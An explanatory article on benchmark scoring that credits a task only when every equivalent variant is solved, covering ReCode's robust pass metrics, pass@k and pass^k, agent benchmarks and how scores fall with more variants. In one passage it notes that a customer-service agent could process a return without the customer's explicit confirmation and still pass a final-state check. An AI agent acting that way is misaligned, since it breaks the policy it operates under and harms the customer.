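# Counting a benchmark task as solved only when every equivalent variant is solved

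## What it means to require success on every variant

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an AI system has succeeded at each one. Most benchmarks pose each task once. A few pose it in several versions that ask for the same thing but differ in wording, formatting or surrounding code, and the system gets credit only if it succeeds on all of them. The unchanged version is the original task, each changed version is a variant, and the share of tasks on which the system succeeds on every variant is an all-variants score. The best-known such score is the robust pass metric of ReCode, a benchmark for models that write code, which a team at Amazon released in December 2022.

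*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its variants with a short Python exercise that asks for a function to find every word of at least four characters in a text. One variant is made by translating the description into German and back, which rearranges the sentence. Another puts the function's name in a different common naming style. If a model solves the original and the paraphrase but writes faulty code for the renamed function, the task does not count as solved.

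| Version | Function name | Description | Result (supposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | `find_char_long` | "find all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" | pass |
| Paraphrased description | `find_char_long` | "find all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | pass |
| Renamed function | `findCharLong` | same as the original | fail |

The model solves two of the three versions, so its average score on this task is two thirds. Its all-variants score is the lowest of the three results, which is zero, because one failure means the task doesn't count as solved. If the evaluator leaves out the original, as Wang and colleagues do for robust pass, the average falls to one half and the all-variants score stays at zero.

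Real models have failed in similar ways. Wang and colleagues gave InCoder-6B, a code model from 2022, a task that asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. It solved the original, but when the task description was back-translated, it wrote "not equal" where "equal" belonged, so its function returned the opposite of the right answer. CodeGen-16B-mono, another 2022 model, correctly removed the lowercase letters from a string when the function was named `remove_lowercase`. When the name was `removeLowercase`, it converted the whole string to lowercase instead. Both models are long out of date, but users would have had no reason to expect either failure.

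### How benchmarks judge success

Evaluators of code-writing models mostly rely on unit tests, small programs that call a function with a known input and check the output. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The model sees the first line of a function and its docstring (a plain-language description inside the code) and has to write the rest. Comparing the model's text with a reference solution is less reliable because many different programs do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than right ones.

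Bigger coding tasks work in much the same way. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the system receives a whole project's code and a description of a problem with it. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, describe the two sets of tests that determine whether a repair succeeds. Tests in the first set fail before the repair and must pass after it, while tests in the second already pass and must still pass afterward.

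The systems that attempt such repairs are usually agents, in which a language model works through many steps and uses tools. When the task isn't coding, evaluators often check the final state of the agent's environment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database. In one task, the customer ends up returning a water bottle. However the conversation went, the agent succeeds if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include two sums of money that the customer wanted to know.

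*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving agent benchmarks, calls this final-state evaluation and notes that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. More seriously, an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass, as Yao and colleagues note. But final states and unit tests are both convenient for making variants, because the evaluator can reword the request and keep the same check.

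### Repeated attempts at the same task

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. Sampled runs on the same input can therefore give different results.

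Greedy runs don't always repeat exactly, because rounding errors vary slightly with hardware and batch size. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models greedily under twelve hardware and batch-size settings. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the settings. The variation on those problems disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

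Given this run-to-run randomness, the model in the opening example may have failed on `findCharLong` either because of the name or because it sometimes fails this task whatever the name. Mahmud and colleagues argue that, for agents, a passing run on the original and a failing run on a variant are not enough to conclude that the change caused the failure.

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at one task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an evaluator runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

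$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the evaluator then averages over tasks. The fractions simply count groups of *k* runs. Say that eight runs out of ten succeed and *k* is 2. There are 45 ways to pick two runs from ten. In one of them both runs failed, so pass@2 is 44/45, or about 0.98. In 28 of them both succeeded, so pass^2 is 28/45, or about 0.62. With *k* at 1 the two measures coincide, at 0.8.

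The choice between them makes a large difference to how good a system looks. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. That is the right way to count if somebody can test all hundred programs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent has no such luxury, which is why Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. On their retail tasks GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. (If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight straight successes would have been far rarer still, around 2%. The model must have found some of the tasks much more reliable going than others.)

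pass^k is a close relative of the all-variants score, since both take one failure as decisive. The difference is that pass^k repeats an identical task, whereas an all-variants score changes the way the evaluator puts it. In τ-bench itself the line blurs a little, because the simulated customer words things differently from run to run.

### What counts as the same task

An all-variants score makes sense only if the variants are semantically equivalent, meaning they have the same correct outcomes, so success can be judged by the same tests or the same final state. "At least four characters" and "four characters or more" are equivalent, but "more than four characters" is a different task despite its similar wording.

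Mahmud and colleagues define equivalence exactly for rewritten code. Two versions of a project are equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run forever. Nobody can try every input, so evaluators run the project's existing tests on the rewritten code. Mahmud and colleagues call the result evidence rather than proof of equivalence. English descriptions have no such exact definition, so evaluators have to rely on people's judgement of whether two sentences mean the same.

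Software testers use a related method called metamorphic testing, which helps when nobody knows the right output. They run a program on several related inputs and check the outputs against each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way links, where swapping the start and the destination should not change the distance. A program can pass such a test with outputs that are consistent but wrong. A benchmark with unit tests also checks each answer, so an evaluator can require answers to be correct as well as consistent.

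### Where the rule comes from

The scoring rule reached code from research on language tasks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) worried that models were doing well on test sets by picking up accidental regularities in them. They asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, and called each item together with its edits a contrast set. In one dataset, the model judges whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. One true sentence states that a single photograph shows two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats makes it false. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right.

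Getting every item in a set right was much harder than getting single items right. On the photograph task, the model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, but it got everything right in only 30.1% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of their ten datasets and did nearly as well on the edited items as on the originals, so the edits had not made those questions much harder for people.

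Contrast sets are the forerunner of this scoring rule, but their variants differ from those in the opening example. Gardner and colleagues' edits usually change the correct answer, and a model fails by not responding to them. Semantically equivalent variants keep the correct answer the same, so a model fails when it responds to a change that should make no difference. Gardner and colleagues also caution, and this applies to equivalent variants too, that a failure reveals a weakness but success on the whole set can't confirm that there is none, because no set contains every possible edit.

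Wang and colleagues applied the rule to code generation, using prompt variants that keep the original meaning. They counted a model as robust on a prompt only if it produced a correct solution for every perturbed version. They argued that code suits this approach because tests can check the program for each variant objectively, while judging whether two generated paragraphs are equally good is subjective. They collected more than thirty ways of altering a prompt, from adding typos to the description to swapping one kind of loop for another, and extended pass@k to cover groups of variants. Researchers still use the metric. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies it to a system that translates programs from C into Rust, and *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports it for HumanEval.

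### Why require every variant, and why hesitate

The most common argument for the rule is that users phrase the same request in different ways. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for altering docstrings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent is not fit for real use if it can help a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" but not one who writes "end my plan".

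Whether to average results across phrasings or require success on all of them depends on what the score is for. If each customer sends one phrasing and the variants are a fair sample of what customers write, the average gives the share of customers who get what they asked for. Rabanser and colleagues use averages to score robustness to rewording, dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. Requiring success on every variant is better suited to judging whether a task is safe to hand over however someone words it. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, favour the worst case for this reason, as a lower bound on what a user may get. They also found that the worst phrasing of a request differed from model to model and was hard to predict, so users can't be expected to avoid it.

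The other argument is that a lucky pass should not count. This argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that read images, therefore repeats each question with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses independently each time passes all four rotations once in 256 tries on average, and a model that always picks the same letter never passes. However, the stricter rule may not change how models rank, since *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) finds broadly the same ranking under this rule as under ordinary scoring.

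The argument is weaker for code, because random Python would almost never pass half a dozen unit tests. A model can still get lucky if the original task's wording resembles something it has seen before, and variants are a reasonable way to detect that. They are less useful for detecting a lucky process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful agent runs on SWE-bench tasks and classed 10.7% as lucky passes, in which the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress or skipped checking its work. An agent could work this way on every variant and still get full credit if each repair ended up correct.

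The main worry about the rule is that the score depends on how many variants the evaluator chose. If the existing results stay fixed, adding a variant can lower the score or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so a system can look worse merely because somebody tested it more thoroughly. Cao and colleagues, for example, used eleven phrasings of each request and scored each response by its estimated chance of beating one from GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all the phrasings, which is what an evaluator could expect from picking one at random. Counting only the worst of the eleven for each request lowered the average to 9.4%. These are win rates for an old model, not passes and failures, but taking a minimum works the same way for unit tests.

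Mahmud and colleagues draw their variants at random from a distribution they specify in advance, and estimate the agent's mean success rate over it. Running more variants would estimate the same quantity more precisely. But adding variants to an all-variants score changes what it measures, so a published score is hard to compare with any other unless it comes with the number and kind of variants used.

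## How robust pass metrics are calculated

ReCode reports three metrics for each model. Robust pass is the all-variants score, robust drop compares that score with the one on the original tasks, and robust relative counts how many results change in either direction. Each metric's name includes the number of variants, *s*, and the number of attempts, *k*. Wang and colleagues used five variants and one attempt at each for their main results, so robust pass is written there as $\text{RP}_5@1$. The formulas are easy to interpret in that setting, but less so when a model gets several attempts.

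### Robust pass

For one task *x* and one variant type, such as adding typos to the description, the evaluator generates *s* variants $x_1, \dots, x_s$ using different random choices. The model then writes *n* programs for each variant. The *i*-th program for the *j*-th variant is $f_i(x_j)$, and unit tests determine whether it is correct.

It helps to picture the programs in a grid, with a column for each variant and a row for each attempt. Row 1 holds the model's first program for every variant, row 2 its second, and so on. A row is perfect if every program in it is correct. In ReCode's notation, $c_{i,s}(x)$ is 1 if row *i* is perfect and 0 if it isn't, and $rc_s(x)$ is the number of perfect rows:

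$$rc_s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,s}(x), \qquad \text{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \binom{n-rc_s(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over all tasks. The expression in brackets is the usual estimate of pass@k, with perfect rows in place of correct programs. It gives the chance that *k* rows picked at random include at least one perfect row. If fewer than *k* rows are imperfect, any *k* rows must include a perfect one, so the bracket equals 1. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) states the same convention for ordinary pass@k.

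With greedy decoding, the model writes one program per variant, so the grid has a single row and *n* and *k* are both 1. The formula then reduces to the share of tasks for which the model gets all *s* variants right. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), which extends ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript, writes this share as $RC_s/N$, where $RC_s$ is the number of such tasks and *N* is the total number of tasks.

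### Robust drop and robust relative

The grid has no column for the original task. The original enters only in the other two metrics, the first of which is robust drop:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}.$$

Here pass@k is the model's score on the original tasks. If a model solves 40% of the originals and has a robust pass of 30%, its robust drop is 25%. Robust drop is undefined for a model that solves none of the originals.

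A task can count toward robust pass even if the model fails the original, so robust pass can exceed the original pass rate, making robust drop negative. For example, GPT-J, an early open model, solved 17.6% of the original completion tasks made from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two sides of a comparison in the given code (turning `a < b` into `b > a`, for example), it solved all the variants on 21.1% of tasks, for a robust drop of about −20%. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* explains negative values as gains under perturbation. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) gives robust drop a range of 0 to 1, but that would hold only if the original counted as one of the variants.

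A small robust drop can also hide a lot of change, because tasks the model gains make up for tasks it loses. Robust relative counts both. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which reprints ReCode's definitions, gives the version for greedy decoding as

$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[+]} + RC_s^{[-]}}{N}.$$

$RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of losses, meaning tasks where the model solves the original but fails at least one variant. $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number of gains, where it fails the original but solves at least one variant. So losses go by the model's worst result on the variants and gains by its best. An invented benchmark of ten tasks with five variants each shows the effect:

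| Original | Variants solved | Number of tasks | Counts towards robust pass? | Counts towards robust relative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | all 5 | 4 | yes | no |
| pass | 4 or fewer | 2 | no | yes, as losses |
| fail | all 5 | 1 | yes | yes, as a gain |
| fail | 1 to 4 | 1 | no | yes, as a gain |
| fail | none | 2 | no | no |

The model solves six of the ten originals and all five variants of five tasks, so its robust drop is only 17%. But its robust relative is 40%, because its results changed on four of the ten tasks. On one of those four, the model failed the original and solved only some of the variants. That task counts as a gain even though it adds nothing to robust pass.

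Whether a gain should count against a model is debatable, and Wang and colleagues call it only "arguably" non-robust. Robust relative also tends to make weak models look robust, because a model that fails everything never changes its result and gets a perfect zero. Of the nine models Wang and colleagues tested on HumanEval, GPT-J had the lowest robust relative for reworded descriptions, but it solved only 12% of the originals. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics. *Adversarial Attack Classification* instead ranks models by robust pass, then breaks near-ties by robust drop and then robust relative.

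### Pairing attempts across variants

When a model writes several programs per variant, each program's row depends only on the order in which the model wrote it. The third program for one wording therefore shares a row with the third program for another, although nothing else connects them. This arbitrary grouping affects the robust pass score.

Suppose a task has three variants and the model writes four programs for each, and three of the four are correct each time. Each variant's column in the grid then has one failure, which could be in any of the four rows. If the attempts are independent, the 64 possible arrangements are equally likely.

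| Position of the three failures | Perfect rows | $\text{RP}_3@1$ | Share of arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in one row | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 4 in 64 |
| two in one row, one in another | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 36 in 64 |
| in three different rows | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 24 in 64 |

The model's pass rate on each variant is 0.75 in every case, but its robust pass on this task can range from 0.25 to 0.75. The average over all 64 arrangements equals the product of the three pass rates (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), or about 0.42. So for *k* = 1, an evaluator could skip the rows and multiply the pass rates. Both methods estimate the chance that one new attempt at each variant would succeed on all of them, but the product doesn't depend on how the attempts happen to be paired.

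On a whole benchmark, much of this luck averages out. If all 164 HumanEval tasks were like the one in the table, the pairing would typically move the overall score by only about one percentage point. The pairing matters more for results on single tasks or small groups of tasks.

The problem disappears with one greedy program per variant, because a single row can be paired in only one way. Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding for their main comparisons, as does *Proxy Compression*. But one program per variant can't show whether the model would pass that variant nearly always or only slightly more often than not.

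Robust relative has the same pairing problem even when there is only one variant, because it compares each attempt at a variant with an attempt at the original. Wang and colleagues' version for several samples is

$$\text{RR}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[2 - \binom{n-rc_s^{[-]}(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-rc_s^{[+]}(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where $rc_s^{[-]}(x)$ and $rc_s^{[+]}(x)$ count the losses and gains among the *n* rows for one task. Imagine a "variant" that is identical to the original, and a model that solves the task half the time. In a quarter of the rows, on average, the model will pass the original and fail the copy, and in another quarter it will do the opposite. Its robust relative at *k* = 1 is therefore 0.5, although nothing about the task has changed.

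At *k* = 10 the same calculation gives 1.89. Robust relative can exceed 1 because the formula adds the chance of seeing at least one loss to the chance of seeing at least one gain, and with ten attempts both are likely. The range of 0 to 1 that *Adversarial Attack Classification* gives for this metric is therefore guaranteed only at *k* = 1. Wang and colleagues found that robust relative rose with *k*, and explained that more samples give a result more chances to change. Run-to-run randomness alone would produce such a rise, so it is not evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

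### What it means to have *k* attempts

For a single prompt, pass@k has an obvious meaning: the model gets *k* tries and needs one success. With several variants there are two ways to extend it. ReCode's formula requires at least one perfect row among *k*, so the model has to solve all the variants in the same round of attempts. An evaluator could instead require the model to solve each variant at least once in *k* attempts, in whichever rounds the successes come. If the model solves every variant with the same probability *p* and all attempts are independent, the chances are

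$$\underbrace{1-(1-p^s)^k}_{\text{one perfect row among } k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^s}_{\text{each variant solved within } k \text{ attempts}}.$$

At *k* = 1, both metrics equal $p^s$, but for larger *k* they can differ widely. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and there are five variants. Each row has a 1 in 32 chance of being perfect, so ten rows include a perfect one only about 27% of the time. But the chance of failing a given variant on all ten attempts is less than one in a thousand, so the model solves every variant within ten attempts about 99.5% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need 73 attempts at each variant under ReCode's rule and six under the other. These figures are derived from the definitions, not measured on any model.

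The second rule is closer to the usual purpose of pass@k. If every variant is solvable within ten attempts, a user who can test the programs will get a working one whichever wording they choose. ReCode's rule fits a user who tries all five wordings in each of ten rounds and needs one round in which all five succeed, and it is hard to think of a practical case like that. The second rule is also easier to estimate, because the evaluator calculates ordinary pass@k for each variant and multiplies the results, without pairing attempts across variants.

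Descriptions of the metric don't always make clear which rule applies. *Adversarial Attack Classification* describes robust pass as producing the correct output "within the top k outcomes" under perturbation, which could mean either rule. *A Multi-Language Perspective* specifies *k* programs for each variant but sets *k* to 1, so it doesn't need a rule for combining them. Wang and colleagues' experiments with larger *k* use a single variant per task, so the two rules give the same result.

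*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, the study of translation from C into Rust, calculates something else again under the name robust pass@k. It works out pass@5 for each version of a C program and takes the lowest value. It also includes the unchanged code among the versions it draws from, which ReCode does not. In the example with five variants and a pass probability of 0.5, the three calculations give:

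| Calculation | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one perfect row among *k* (ReCode) | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Each variant solved within *k* attempts | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| Lowest pass@k of any variant (C-to-Rust study) | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Taking the lowest pass@k is the most lenient of the three methods, and it differs from the others even at *k* = 1. It gives the success rate on the model's weakest variant, while the other two require success on all the variants together. In the earlier example with three variants, it would give 0.75, the same as the luckiest pairing. The C-to-Rust study also reports the highest pass@5 of any version, because its system can check each translation automatically and keep the best.

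### Pooling variant types into a category

The formulas so far apply to one variant type at a time. ReCode has 28 types in four categories: changes to the docstring, the function's name, the syntax of code already in the prompt, and that code's format. For each category it reports one pooled score, which counts a task as solved only if the model solves every variant of every type in the category.

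There are ten docstring types and six syntax types, so five variants of each would make 50 docstring variants and 30 syntax variants. The real numbers are lower because some types are deterministic (the tool that converts sentences to the past tense, for example, always gives the same output for a given sentence), and Wang and colleagues ran these only once.

| Category | Variant types | Types with random choices | Variants per task |
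|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | 7 | 38 |
| Function name | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| Code syntax | 6 | at most 5 | at most 26 |
| Code format | 6 | 1 | 10 |

The syntax figures are upper limits because one renaming type always picks the name a language model rates most likely. Wang and colleagues don't list this type as deterministic, but by their description it should give the same result every time.

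The label $\text{RP}_5@1$ is the same whether the model must solve one variant, five or 38. A category's pooled score can't be higher than the score for its hardest type, and it is usually lower because different types cause failures on different tasks. On HumanEval, for example, CodeGen-16B-mono scored 17.7% on each of its two hardest docstring types but 12.8% on the whole docstring category. A model may therefore look more robust to formatting than to rewording partly because the formatting category has about a quarter as many variants.

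The original prompts also differ between categories. A prompt must contain code before its syntax or format can be changed, so for these two categories Wang and colleagues add the first half of a correct solution. This makes the task much easier. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the HumanEval originals without the added code and 54.9% with it, so a robust drop of 50% would mean losing about 15 percentage points in the docstring category and 27 in the syntax category.

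*A Multi-Language Perspective* keeps five copies of every variant, even when all five are identical, and says the duplicates don't affect its results. That is true under greedy decoding, apart from rounding errors, because the model would give the same answer each time. But the study describes its metrics as greedy while reporting a sampling temperature of 0.2. With sampling, five identical prompts are five attempts at the same variant, and requiring all five to succeed is pass^5. A variant that the model solves 90% of the time would pass only 59% of the time. The study also reports a more lenient score that gives credit for solving some of the five.

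*Proxy Compression* also averages the four category scores, and its best model gets 19.8%. This is not the share of tasks on which the model solved every variant, because a task can count as solved in the format category but not in the docstring category. The share of tasks solved in all four categories can't be higher than the lowest category score, and it can't be calculated from the average.

### The same rule for agents

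Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how people build and evaluate agents, gives a simpler formula called WorstSucc, next to an average called RobustSucc:

$$\text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{j} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{RobustSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bar{r}_i.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent succeeds on the *j*-th changed version of task *i* and 0 if it fails, and $\bar{r}_i$ is the average of $r_{ij}$ over all versions of that task. If an agent succeeds on four of a task's five versions, the task adds 0.8 to the RobustSucc sum and 0 to the WorstSucc sum. Each version has one result and there is no *k*, so the pairing problem and the ambiguity about attempts don't arise. If the versions are ReCode's variants and the model answers each once, WorstSucc equals robust pass with *k* = 1.

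A single run is less reliable for judging an agent than for judging a model that decodes greedily, because an agent takes many steps and its tools may behave differently each time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs however the task is worded. Its RobustSucc should be about 0.9, but with five versions its WorstSucc should be about 0.59. The formula does not distinguish this drop from a real weakness on some of the versions.

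Xu has the evaluator measure run-to-run randomness separately, by repeating each task with several random seeds and calculating the variance of the results. For 0-or-1 results, the variance is the success rate times the failure rate, or 0.09 for the agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The survey doesn't combine this variance with WorstSucc. An evaluator could also use the repeated runs to work out how often five identical runs would all succeed, and compare that with the result for five different versions.

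Xu considers a broader range of changes than ReCode does, including noisy instructions, altered screen layouts, missing information and unreliable tools. If an instruction leaves out the date of a flight, the agent may be unable to book the right flight, however capable it is, and the correct response may be to ask for the date. WorstSucc is therefore an all-variants score in the sense used for code only if the evaluator uses only changes that keep the same correct outcomes.

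## How the score depends on the number of variants

An extra variant can lower an all-variants score but never raise it. How fast the score falls depends on whether the system's failures are concentrated on a few tasks or spread over many.

### Why another variant can't raise the score

Take a single task, and let $r_j$ be 1 if the system solves variant *j* and 0 if it fails. The task counts as solved if the product $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_s$ is 1. One more variant multiplies this product by $r_{s+1}$, which is either 1 or 0, so

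$$\prod_{j=1}^{s+1} r_j \;=\; r_{s+1}\prod_{j=1}^{s} r_j \;\le\; \prod_{j=1}^{s} r_j .$$

When a variant is added, a solved task either stays solved or becomes a failure, and a failed task stays failed. The all-variants score is the fraction of tasks solved, so it can't rise. The same proof works for ReCode's robust pass with several attempts per variant. Its results for each task form a grid with a row for each attempt and a column for each variant, and a row passes only if every result in it is a pass. A new variant adds a column, which can make a passing row fail but can't make a failing row pass.

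Adding a variant cannot raise the score if the results on the existing variants stay fixed. If the evaluator also reruns those variants, the score may rise by chance. An average over variants, however, rises whenever the system does better on the new variant than it did on average on the old ones.

ReCode's other two metrics also can't improve as variants are added. Robust drop grows because the original pass rate stays the same while robust pass falls. Robust relative grows because each new variant is another chance for a task's result to differ from the original, in either direction. A worsening trend is therefore not a finding in itself. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew from none to five. The number of distinct answers can't fall as paraphrases are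 added, so only the size of the increase is informative.

### How fast the score falls

Suppose an evaluator draws each task's variants at random and runs the system once on each. Let θ be the system's success rate on a given task, meaning the chance that it solves a randomly drawn variant in one run. If the draws and runs are independent, it solves all *s* variants with probability $\theta^s$. The expected score is the average of this over tasks:

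$$A(s) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^s].$$

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the same formula for pass^k, where the runs repeat an identical task.

Now compare three invented systems that all succeed 90% of the time on average. The uniform system has a 0.9 chance on every task. The all-or-nothing system always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. The graded system finds some tasks harder than others, and its success rates follow a Beta(9,1) distribution, one of a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Half of its tasks have success rates above 0.93, and about one in 500 has a rate below 0.5. Its score has a simple form:

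$$A(s) = \int_0^1 \theta^s \cdot 9\theta^8 \, d\theta = \frac{9}{9+s}.$$

| System | *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Graded | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging over variants would give all three systems the same score. If a task counts as solved only when all 50 of its variants are solved, the all-or-nothing system still scores 0.90, but the uniform one scores 0.005.

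These two systems are the extremes. Any system with an average success rate of *m* has an expected all-variants score between $m^s$ and *m*. The score can't exceed *m* because $\theta^s$ is never larger than θ. It can't fall below $m^s$ because the curve of $\theta^s$ bends upward, so spreading out the success rates while keeping *m* fixed raises the average of $\theta^s$ (Jensen's inequality). With five variants, an average success rate of 0.9 therefore puts the expected score between 0.59 and 0.90.

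The spread of success rates also determines how quickly the score falls when *s* is large. Doubling the number of variants squares the uniform system's score, but only about halves the graded system's. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for pass@k, if success rates follow a Beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts falls as a power of *k*. Swapping success and failure in this result gives an all-variants score that falls as a power of *s*.

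Under a plain Beta distribution, the score always falls toward zero as variants are added, because no task has a success rate of exactly 1. A real system may have tasks that it practically never fails, which would give its score a floor. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions an earlier claim that a plain Beta distribution is too inflexible for real benchmarks. Tironi and colleagues allow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, though one was enough for their largest set of questions with five runs per question.

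Cao and colleagues measured such a curve in 2024 on RobustAlpacaEval, their benchmark with eleven phrasings of each request. They took every possible subset of the phrasings, found the worst score in each subset, and averaged over all subsets of the same size. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-chat, as win rates against GPT-4:

| Number of phrasings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
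| Average worst score (%) | 29.2 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Cao and colleagues concluded that the scores converge quickly and that ten paraphrases are enough, but the scores show little sign of levelling off. Doubling the number of phrasings from one to two, two to four, four to eight or five to ten lowers the score by 27–29% each time. The later drops look small mainly because each added phrasing is a smaller proportional increase in the number of phrasings. Wang and colleagues, who tried one to ten variants on ReCode, also describe a levelling off, and recommend five as a balance between strictness and the amount of evaluation needed.

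### Comparing scores

The uniform system scores 0.59 with five variants, and the graded system scores 0.47 with ten. Someone who saw only these two numbers would choose the uniform system, although the graded one scores higher with both five and ten variants. Scores are therefore not comparable when the number of variants differs, even if everything else about the benchmarks is the same.

Using the same number of variants for every system makes the comparison fair, but the ranking may hold only for that number. Suppose one system has a 0.95 chance of solving each variant of every task, independently, and another always solves the same 85% of tasks. The first system scores higher with three variants (0.86 to 0.85) but lower with four (0.81 to 0.85).

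Real rankings also change, even without variants. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems three times on each of 555 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and updates business records. It reported both the mean success rate and the share of tasks solved in all three rounds.

| Model | Mean success (%) | Rank | Solved in all three rounds (%) | Rank |
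|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.53 | 1 | 78.20 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.29 | 2 | 73.47 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.76 | 3 | 74.77 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.58 | 4 | 75.14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.07 | 7 | 73.83 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks second on the mean but sixth on the stricter measure. Only ten tasks separate second place from sixth on that measure, so another three rounds could easily change the order.

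An evaluator who has kept the result for every variant can calculate the score for any smaller number. The formula is the one for pass^k, with variants in place of repeated runs. If the system passed *c* of the *n* variants of a task, the estimate for *s* variants is

$$\binom{c}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Suppose a system passes nine of a task's ten variants. It gets no credit at *s* = 10. At *s* = 5, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five variants leave out the failed one, so the estimate is 0.5. Averaging these estimates over tasks gives a score comparable with one from a benchmark that uses five variants of the same kind.

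This estimate is unbiased if the variants are random draws. A simpler method, raising the pass rate to the power *s*, gives 0.59 in the same example, but Tironi and colleagues point out that its estimates are too high on average. The unbiased formula can't estimate the score for more variants than were tested. To extrapolate, an evaluator has to make an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks. With ten runs per task, Tironi and colleagues' fitted Beta mixtures predicted pass^60 with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler method. They recommend the unbiased formula whenever there are enough runs to use it.

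For a single task, the unbiased estimate is very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. The formula estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, which the formula gives only on average over many sets of ten runs. The estimate is therefore much more useful for a whole benchmark than for one task.

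### Separating the variants from run-to-run randomness

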